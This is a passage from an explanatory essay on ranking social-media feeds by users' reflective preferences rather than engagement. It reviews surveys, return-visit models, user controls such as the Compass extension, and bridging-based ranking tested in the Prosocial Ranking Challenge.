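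Thoma defends a cautious method devised by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. It discards only choices that are clearly mistakes, then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Because it is so cautious, it often leaves options unranked. If Ruth picks Spanish at breakfast and gossip at bedtime, neither ranks higher unless there is separate evidence that the bedtime choice is a mistake. Without that evidence, the company would have to leave the choice to her. That is a sensible default, but critics of engagement ranking hope for much more.

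### Borrowed ideals and idle pleasures

Ruth may say she wants to learn Spanish because it sounds better than watching gossip. Researchers call this social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Social pressure can also shape someone's choice of career. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. A feed that promoted the career she once said she wanted would serve her parents' wishes instead of hers.

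But the lawyer recognises the pressure by reflecting on why she became a lawyer, so her case is a reason to distrust quickly stated ideals, not to give up on reflection. An ideal also isn't false just because other people inspired it. Callard observes that when parents, teachers and lovers help someone acquire values, they assist that person's own effort and don't replace it. A company could ask Ruth privately, on several different days, whether she would want to speak Spanish even if nobody ever knew. This would reduce the bias, though probably not remove it.

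Serving ideals may also undervalue leisure. Infante and colleagues point out that a two-year-old who wants chocolate is not making a mistake. The child wants a pleasant experience and would get one, even if a parent has good reason to refuse. A tired adult watching gossip may not be making a mistake either.

Defenders of reflective preferences can reply that reflection doesn't have to be puritanical. Someone who thinks carefully about their week may well decide to keep some idle evenings, so a feed that replaced all of Ruth's gossip with grammar would misread her. This reply doesn't cover pleasures she regrets. The two-self model gives those pleasures no value, which seems too strict, but none of the four accounts shows how much they should count.

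### When the feed shapes the reflection

Reflection may also depend on what the system has already shown people. Brown imagines Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. When her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she infers that she behaves like one and limits contact with her relatives. But the software may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. If so, her reflection is sincere but rests on a false premise, and a system that learned from her conclusions would be learning from the results of its own mistake.

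Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems shape reflection, and argue that this is unavoidable. In their view, people have several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and form all of them through interaction with their surroundings. Even a question can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern a system's influence instead of trying to eliminate it, and they propose five constraints:

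- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's layers of preference against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve when they look back.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a comparison system.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
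- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The fourth constraint would rule out misleading Farah, but some of the others are dangerous on their own. A feed could achieve inner coherence by extinguishing Ruth's ambition to learn Spanish, since her wants would then no longer conflict. Looking back, she might even approve. Bounded influence is the main protection against this, and it depends on the baseline against which influence is measured. Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path includes harm such as addiction. They also leave open how to measure each quantity and how much change to tolerate. Designers can use the framework to identify the value judgements involved, but they still have to make them.

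### Paternalism

A company that decides Ruth's better self wants Spanish may seem to treat her like the two-year-old. Thaler and Sunstein faced the same complaint about "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people's choices. They answered that a cafeteria has to display its food in some order and will influence customers whatever it does, so it may as well make them better off "as judged by themselves". A feed also has to put something first, so it too will influence its users.

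Infante and colleagues reply that describing people's choices as mistakes makes paternalism look more innocent than it is. The planner appears to be helping people do what they really want, but they may have no settled preference. This is a serious objection to a company inferring Ruth's goals and acting on them without telling her.

This objection is much weaker if Ruth sets the goal herself, can see how it changes her feed and can drop it whenever she likes. Extrapolated volition is harder to reconcile with this kind of consent, because it may call for something she hasn't asked for. But the company can often give her the missing information and let her decide. For example, if ten minutes a day won't make her conversational, the company can tell her so before she starts.

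Sugden has since proposed avoiding judgements about people's preferences altogether. As Thoma explains, his criterion counts people as better off whenever they have more options. A company could satisfy it by adding a Spanish feed beside the existing one and letting Ruth choose between them. The criterion is attractive, but it doesn't determine how to rank the items within either feed, because only one item can come first. The two-self model also suggests that extra options can leave people worse off by giving the impulsive self more to react to.

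### Dual use and partial alignment

Vendrov and Nixon recommended this technology but worried about how else companies might use it. A company could use a system that can reduce anger to increase it instead. It could use information about Ruth's long-term goals to help her reach them, or to make the system a larger part of her life. An organisation that controlled such a system could also hide criticism of itself.

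Companies already have some power to manipulate people. Brown cites an account of a leaked Facebook strategy document about working out when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Abandoning work on reflective preferences would not prevent such manipulation. But a record of what millions of people most want to become would give manipulators a valuable new tool, so companies would need strict limits on who could use it and for what.

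Partial success carries risks. Vendrov and Nixon gave the example of a better recommender that filters out text that predictably makes people angry, but they also warned that such a system could suppress justified anger, such as anger at genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. It might also hide political positions that tend to upset people. They were unsure whether this would be better or worse than promoting outrage. The filter fails for the same reason that clicks do, because calm is only a proxy for what people want, and on reflection many would choose to be angry about a genocide.

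### Partisans who approve of their own hostility

Ruth's neighbour Tom watches videos attacking the other party and is proud of it. He wants to be the kind of person who hates that party's supporters, and he thinks the time is well spent. He may also aspire to become a fiercer campaigner. A feed that served his second-order desires, his planner or his aspirations would show him more attacks. Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter suggests that Tom isn't far-fetched, because ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

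Extrapolated volition offers the most hope here. If Tom's hostility depends on false beliefs about his opponents, a better-informed Tom might feel less of it. But he might also learn of real misconduct, or his hostility might come from a conflict of values that no information would resolve. A company that wants to reduce division by limiting what Tom sees therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on his agreement.

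### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers such a reason by arguing that preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Ruth may want to learn Spanish to talk to her mother-in-law or to seem cultured. French would be useless for the first purpose but might serve the second just as well. A system given only her ranking of Spanish above gossip couldn't distinguish these cases.

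People's rankings also have gaps. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may prefer neither without regarding them as equal. A feed's scoring formula cannot represent this, because it gives every item a number.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the usual method of inferring preferences from behaviour. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with some random error:

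P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

Here β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose Ruth chooses gossip over Spanish nine times in ten. Then exp(β × difference in utility) = 9, so gossip's utility is higher by about 2.2/β. For any positive β, the model implies that she prefers gossip and that she chose Spanish by mistake. It cannot represent someone who gives in to the same temptation every night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models that allow for people's limited time and attention and give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought.

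Their larger proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A librarian might have a comparable role, finding readers the books they ask for without a theory of who they really are, but refusing to help one reader harass another. Under such a standard, a feed could limit the most hostile videos even though Tom wants them, because the people targeted in those videos would also have had a say in the standard.

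Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument. The users of a global platform may never agree on a standard, and powerful groups could dominate the negotiation. A company would still need to know what Ruth wants, as a good librarian does, because preferences would remain important evidence even though they would no longer settle every question.

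### Conditions for a defensible target

These objections don't rule out serving reflective preferences, but a company that tried to do so would have to meet some demanding conditions:

1. The system acts on a personal goal only if the user has set or confirmed it, on more than one occasion and in more than one mood.
2. Enjoyment counts unless the user disowns it, and where the user's considered answers conflict, the system leaves the choice open.
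3. Users can see what the system has inferred about them and why, correct it, and abandon a goal as easily as they set it.
4. The company measures how its system changes people's preferences against a comparison it has chosen in advance, so that lowering their ambitions can't pass for success.
5. People outside the company help to set limits that protect others from what a user wants to see or spread.

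Kanwal and Tran argue that such requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A feed that Ruth uses for an hour every evening could not reasonably ignore most of this list, though a shop that recommends socks could.

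## Methods for learning what users want on reflection

A company can learn users' reflective preferences by asking them, inferring the preferences from what they do, or letting them steer the feed themselves. Large platforms have surveyed users for years. Inference has a detailed theory but little testing on real people, and some of the newest steering tools have had only small trials.

### Surveying a few users and predicting the rest

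Nobody would answer a question about every post, so platforms survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. An engineering account on the website Enggist describes how one video platform does this. Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matched their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a model to predict them. This model can be small because its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions.

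The company then adds the predicted answer to the ranking score. The quarrel about parking and the tutorial on mending a tap scored 1.45 and 0.72 on engagement. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that the user would call the quarrel worth their time and a 70% chance for the tutorial, and the company gives this prediction a weight of 2:

quarrel = 1.45 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.85

tutorial = 0.72 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.12

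The tutorial now ranks first, as it would at any weight above 1.46.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people from industry and research. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts. Pinterest has publicly explained why it looks beyond engagement. Its chief executive warned that ranking can otherwise promote the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

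Surveys have two advantages over clicks. A small minority of users often produces most of the engagement on a platform, but a random survey can also reach the rest. Users can also explain their reasons in a survey, whereas a like on a photograph from an awards ceremony might be for the singer, the dress or the event.

But the predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they account for about 4% of the variation. If half of all answers are "yes", about two thirds of the predictions from a well-calibrated model this weak would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a gap as wide as 0.2 to 0.7 would be rare. With more typical predictions of 0.45 for the quarrel and 0.55 for the tutorial, the company would need a weight above 7.3 to put the tutorial first.

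Weak predictions of survey answers can still improve a feed as a whole. If the predictions followed a bell curve and the company showed only the top tenth of posts, the share that people call worth their time would rise from half to about two thirds. A real feed would gain less, because its ranking also includes engagement terms. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users than others, and that its performance differed between subjects such as cats and politics.

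### What a survey answer measures

Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4. "Worth your time" is also a low bar, and doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

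A company can also choose a survey question to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen for that reason is a poor way to learn what users want, though it may be a sensible way to find misinformation.

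Timing also matters. Someone asked about a video seconds after it ends has had little chance to reflect, so the answer may be only another momentary preference. Some platforms instead ask about the last session at the start of the next one, so someone who kept watching until half past twelve could answer after a night's sleep. This gives users more time to reflect, but it misses everyone who never comes back, and an answer about a whole session doesn't identify which videos the user regretted.

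In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Broader benefits are much harder to detect, because changes to ranking typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

When Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", it checked whether people were better off but did not publish the results. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Like other tests on individuals, this one could have missed broader effects, but a company can't assume that a ranking built to improve people's lives does so.

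### Training on ideals

Most platform surveys ask how good or interesting a post is, not what kind of reader a person hopes to be. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles on how much they would "actually" want to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. The same people also said how likely they were to read each article now and how likely to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from the now-or-later answers about the other 42.

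In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave now-or-later answers for the 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. For some it was the article with the highest predicted actual rating, for others the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, and for the rest a random choice. People could take the recommended article or a random one, but in the end everyone read the recommended article, so the ratings include reluctant readers. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the table gives average ratings from 1 to 7:

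| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These results support the claim that people's behaviour differs from what they want on reflection. A company that judged the systems by clicks would have kept the actual-preference system, even though that system's users felt less well served. Readers gave up some enjoyment for the benefit, which is a loss unless they disown that enjoyment.

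The experiment probably makes the trade look more favourable than it would be on a real platform. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, and the two would conflict less for most posts in a feed. Their models were also better at finding ideals than impulses. In the training data, the ideal model's picks scored 15 points out of 100 higher than the actual model's picks on ideal ratings, but only 4 points lower on actual ratings. A large platform can predict impulses much more accurately, so it would have more engagement to lose.

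It is also unclear whether the system learned much about individuals. People rated their personalised ideal picks only 3 points higher than the single article that people on average most wanted, ideally, to read. The ideal model tended to recommend tips on personal finance, while the actual model favoured a paternity scandal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from articles that nearly everyone considers worthy. People also gave their ratings immediately after reading a single article, and some may have said they felt better off because that seemed the right answer. The experiment was too short to show whether they would still want the finance tips after reading them for a month.

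### The inversion problem

Surveys reach few people, while records of behaviour cover everyone who uses a product. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues compare a company that has only such records to a submarine commander who knows only how long sonar pings take to return. The commander can locate another vessel because physics gives the speed of sound in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, a company needs to know how preferences produce clicks in order to infer preferences from clicks, and recording more clicks doesn't supply that knowledge.

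Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. This held even after the auditors allowed for interest in the content. When the auditors asked, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this difference arose because people choose friends deliberately but scroll automatically, so the feed learned a bias that its users did not endorse.

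They suggest using this difference between quick and slow behaviour. Clicking is usually more automatic than finishing an article or writing a comment. If people constantly click on one kind of post but rarely finish it, the company has reason to doubt that the clicks reflect what they want. A small survey can then help explain the gap. In their example of a pantry that restocks itself, a survey might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes don't much mind. The pantry could then treat the two groups differently without surveying every customer.

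Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed formal techniques for learning what each user wants on reflection. A partial solution can still help. Search engines improved after their designers learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on a result partly because it is near the top, and corrected for this.

### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, apply the idea to a slower behaviour, which is coming back. The researchers, all at Meta, begin with the two-self model and assume that each visit makes another more likely for two reasons. Moreish content leaves an urge that fades fast, while useful content gives the person a reason to return that fades slowly. The rate at which someone visits is then:

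visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers all past visits, and s is the time since each one. The person would visit at rate μ even without the influence of past visits. Each session directly prompts, on average, α₁ further visits through its moreishness and α₂ through its usefulness. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the effect of moreishness fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

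The researchers' simulations mostly used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose the unit of time is a day, and compare a mostly moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with a mostly useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4):

| Increase in visits a day | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| After one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| After two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Total extra visits prompted directly** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

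Both sessions prompt the same number of extra visits, so a company has to look at the timing of those visits to tell the sessions apart. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on the timing of visits and the content of each session would separate the two effects. The system could then rank posts by usefulness alone.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users. Its recommendations reached the maximum usefulness in the simulation, while a system that ranked by moreishness and usefulness together achieved only about half as much when the two were slightly opposed. Because the researchers generated the data from their own model, the test shows only that the method works if the model is right. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many,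 so a company would probably have to pool data from similar people, as the researchers suggest.

The proof also assumes that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A real feed updates after every visit, which breaks this assumption.

The most serious difficulty is that the return-visit model would count a lasting habit as lasting usefulness. *Digital Addiction* found in an experiment that habits can last for weeks. When Agarwal and colleagues made the effects of habit and usefulness fade at the same rate in a simulation, the method could no longer separate them. They leave long-term addiction out of the model and accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than clicks. That is plausible, but the method would be least reliable for people with lasting habits,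 who most need help.

### Return measures on live platforms

Companies have tried simpler versions. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking that took account of whether people would revisit a pin, tested on Pinterest for two months with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited pins rose by around 1%, and the number of active users by 0.08%. Going back to a recipe is usually more deliberate than pausing at a video, but people also return to things they wish they could leave alone.

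Watch time alone would not show when people are putting up with a feed, so another approach is to look for signs that they are. Surveys in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) linked tolerating unwanted recommendations to weaker loyalty. The researchers therefore added signs of tolerance to the ranking on a live platform and measured whether users returned the next day.

Measuring behaviour over a longer period doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to reflective preferences. The shopping-search system in *DCEO* (2026) learns how to weight its predictions for whatever long-term goal its designers choose. It put 99.9% of the weight on predicted clicks when the goal was clicks over four days, and 53% when the goal was purchases over the same period.

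Return figures can also mislead when a recommender has improved. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which an A/B test can give contradictory signals about the quality of recommendations and the share of users who leave. For example, a better system might persuade some jazz fans to stay with a pop-heavy music service. Because they are harder to please than pop fans, the average quality of recommendations among remaining users could then fall.

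A company can sometimes serve people better without measuring usefulness. Suppose nine listeners in ten prefer pop and one prefers jazz, but all of them will play whatever the service offers. If it offers only pop, everyone still plays songs, so the company sees no reason to change. If it offers both on the first visit, the jazz fan picks jazz and the service can offer it from then on. The number of plays stays the same, and the jazz fan is better off. This works when a narrow choice has hidden people's tastes, but it would not help Ruth, who might pick gossip every time it appeared beside a Spanish lesson.

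### How far ahead users must plan

People can also try to train a feed themselves, for instance by refusing to open things they would enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this version of the two-self model, the reflective self decides whether to accept each recommendation and the impulsive self determines how long the person stays with it. The algorithm maximises total time and infers which type of user the person is from what they accept and refuse.

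One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to this person and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. The singer's songs hold people for longer, so the algorithm begins with those. If the person always accepts, they get 8 every time. If they refuse the first song, they get nothing for it, but the algorithm learns what they want and they get 10 every time after that. Let each recommendation count γ times as much to them as the one before:

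always accept = 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)

refuse the first = 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here means looking at least five recommendations ahead. In general:

horizon needed = value of wanted item / (value of wanted item − value of tempting item)

If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the user would have to look 20 recommendations ahead, though they would gain less from succeeding. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer.

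Suppose the person can also press a button that signals disinterest, which takes 0.2 in effort, and that the singer's songs keep them listening twice as long as calm music does. The algorithm then does better with calm music as long as the person accepts fewer than half of the singer's songs. With the button, the person can accept the first song almost half the time and still make their type clear by pressing it. On average they get about 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 from the first recommendation instead of nothing, and the horizon they need falls from 5 to 3.1. The button would not help if pressing it took 4 or more in effort.

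This burden falls on users whose tastes are outweighed by those of others. If enough people wanted calm music at work, the algorithm would recommend it with little or no sacrifice from any of them. The model also makes the generous assumptions that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. The button would achieve nothing if the company ignored it, so giving "not interested" a heavy weight, as X does, matters as much as making the button easy to find.

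### Controls that few people use

Most platforms already have such buttons, but most users don't use them. Platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that, apart from choosing whom to follow, at most a few per cent of users change what they see through controls. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold, which shows that design matters. Defaults matter too. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, so neither figure is a clean measure of what people want.

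Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it trained a model to predict dislikes and added the predictions to its ranking, the "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%. People also abuse controls by reporting or blocking posts to hurt opponents. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count, and have explored scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are.

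Language models allow more flexible controls. Ruth could ask in her own words for less gossip and for Spanish videos she can nearly follow. A language model could judge how well each video fits her request, and the company could add that judgement to the score as it would a survey prediction. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is one system for controlling recommenders in natural language. Two other recent tools are Bonsai, which lets people build a feed from scratch, and Alexandria, which re-ranks a feed by the values a user selects. People at the workshop liked the idea of a conversational assistant but doubted that many users would write full sentences, because so few press a button.

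Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) object in *Compass* that such tools rely on settings outside the feed, so people have to notice that the feed has drifted, remember that the settings exist and work out what to change. Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts unrelated to the chatbot benchmark of almost the same name, raises these issues while people are watching.

### The Compass trial

A Compass user writes a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands it into a list of relevant subjects. As YouTube loads the next few videos, Compass briefly describes each one from its title, tags and three still images, and compares the description with the user's preferences. When the match is uncertain, it asks the user whether the video fits and revises the list. It also suggests new preferences, for example after someone watches several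 gaming clips and then dislikes one.

Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable ones in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that fails, it inserts a suitable video directly into the feed.

Barua and colleagues compared Compass with a version in which people had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Eight people used Compass and seven used the other version, in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days:

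| Outcome | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Preference refinements per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Sense of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

People with the separate page made one refinement in total, and one participant forgot that the software existed. Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them without leaving the feed. Although the trial was small, this is good evidence that prompts make people more likely to use controls.

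The higher share of matching videos is less surprising, because Compass searches for them and adds them to the feed. Compass users also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor did the two versions differ significantly on content people wanted to avoid. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, assigned them to the two versions alternately instead of at random, and call their results suggestive.

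It is also unclear how reflective the preferences were. People mostly asked for subjects, such as New York restaurants, the Champions League or the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or how long they spent on it. Someone could get the football clips they asked for and still spend longer watching them than they would want on reflection.

### Effort, bias, gaming and proof

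The three approaches have different weaknesses:

| | Surveys | Return visits | User controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for users | An occasional question | None | The most, though prompts reduce it |
| Main bias | Wording and flattering answers | Habit | Covers mainly the few who take part |
| Gaming | Hard for users, since the company picks who answers | Moreish content can also raise visits | False reports and simulated activity |
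| Evidence that people benefit | People felt better off after one article | Simulations and a small rise in active users | A greater sense of control among eight people |

Simulated activity could become a problem if tools like Compass spread. Compass simulates viewing on a user's behalf to influence YouTube's algorithm, and a marketer could use the same technique to promote a video to strangers. Platforms that tried to block marketers might also block users' tools. A platform that offered users this control over recommendations itself would avoid the problem, because it could act on their requests directly.

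These methods have different weaknesses, so a company could use one to check another. If Ruth asks for Spanish lessons, says they are worth her time and keeps coming back to them, neither habit alone nor a wish to give flattering answers alone is likely to explain all three. If she asks for lessons but never opens them, the company could ask her whether they are too hard, whether she has changed her mind, or whether the gossip beside them is too tempting, since each answer would call for a different feed.

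Agreement between the methods still doesn't prove that users benefit, particularly when people leave. If Netflix served more documentaries and more people cancelled, as its engineer imagined, the company could learn very little from the cancellations alone. Some people might have found the documentaries dull, in which case Netflix was wrong to rely on their stated ideals. Others might have watched two good ones and decided to spend their evenings on something else. To tell these groups apart, Netflix would have to question people after they cancelled and count some of the cancellations as successes.

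## Ranking content to reduce hostility

Even if a feed served a proud partisan like Tom perfectly, much of the harm from his hostility would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality. A factory's smoke, for example, can harm the next town, and a survey of the factory's satisfied customers won't measure that harm. If division works the same way, a feed that aims to reduce it needs a social objective as well as a personal one.

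In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose that ranking favour content that increases understanding and trust between groups that disagree, which they call bridging. They don't expect people to agree or to stop arguing, and they don't think showing people more posts from the other side is enough. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments with this kind of exposure have both lowered and raised polarization.

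### Two ways to score a post

One kind of bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 80% of one party's supporters would like a post attacking the other party, but only 5% of the other party's supporters would. A post about hospital waiting times would please 45% of both groups. Engagement ranking predicts what a reader will like partly from what similar people liked, so it shows the attack to the first party's supporters. A simple majority vote might also favour the attack. If 60% of the platform's users support the first party and the rest support the other, 50% of all users would like the attack and 45% would like the hospital post.

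A bridging score can instead use the lower of the two parties' approval rates, which is 5% for the attack and 45% for the hospital post. A company would probably add this to its existing score with some weight, w. For a supporter of the first party:

attack = 0.80 + 0.05w

hospital = 0.45 + 0.45w

The hospital post ranks first only if w is above 0.875, so the company would have to give approval across parties almost as much weight as the reader's own taste.

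X already uses approval of this kind to choose which Community Notes to display. These are short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the feature's original name, describes an algorithm that doesn't sort people into parties. It places raters and notes on a continuous scale of opinion, using only the ratings, and in simplified form it assumes that:

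rating = rater's generosity + match between viewpoints + note's helpfulness

If only one camp likes a note, the ranking method attributes most of its good ratings to the viewpoint it shares with those raters, and its helpfulness score stays low. In surveys, people with different political affiliations found notes chosen this way more helpful than notes chosen by a method without bridging. A whole feed is harder to rank this way, because much of what everyone likes has nothing to do with politics. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that a platform could raise its bridging score by promoting puppy videos.

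The other kind of bridging-based ranking judges the text of a post, so it can score one that nobody has seen yet. Google's Jigsaw unit trained classifiers to recognise six constructive qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. A ranking can use the average of these alone, or subtract points for bad qualities:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

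Divisive persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and treating people as outsiders. Toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a nurse writes a furious account of a hospital closure that scores 0.5 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity. A former patient's thank-you note scores 0.3 for constructive qualities and 0 for the other two. The nurse's post ranks first on constructive qualities alone, but deductions for divisive persuasion and toxicity lower its score to 0.1, below the note's 0.3.

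### The experiment

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both kinds of ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American presidential election. Their browser extension sent the first few dozen posts in a person's feed to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The control group's posts took the same route, with the same delay, but came back unchanged. The sample was 9,386 people who used at least one of the platforms on a computer. The researchers chose two of the five algorithms themselves and the other three through a competition:

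| Algorithm | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with constructive qualities up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved divisive and toxic ones down |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California |
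| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed |

The project ran for six months, but participants had used an altered feed for at most four and a half months when they answered the last survey. The two algorithms that only reordered posts started on 6 September 2024. The others started in early October, except on Facebook, where they started on 21 October. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in mid-January.

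The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to the 51st percentile. On the thermometers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, a result that was significant only at the 10% level.

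Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi's team found on X. But Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes feelings about one's own. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which may be a healthy loss of tribal loyalty but isn't the same as thinking better of their opponents.

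General trust in other people rose slightly, by 0.062 standard deviations. There was no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports violence. News knowledge didn't change on average either, although it fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who didn't lean Democratic. That was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

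Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarization. The study had ten preregistered primary outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a p-value below 0.005. I calculate from the published standard errors that the p-value is about 0.02 for polarization and about 0.002 for experience.

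### Comparing the algorithms

Changes in polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and changes in use are in minutes a day. Bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
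| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

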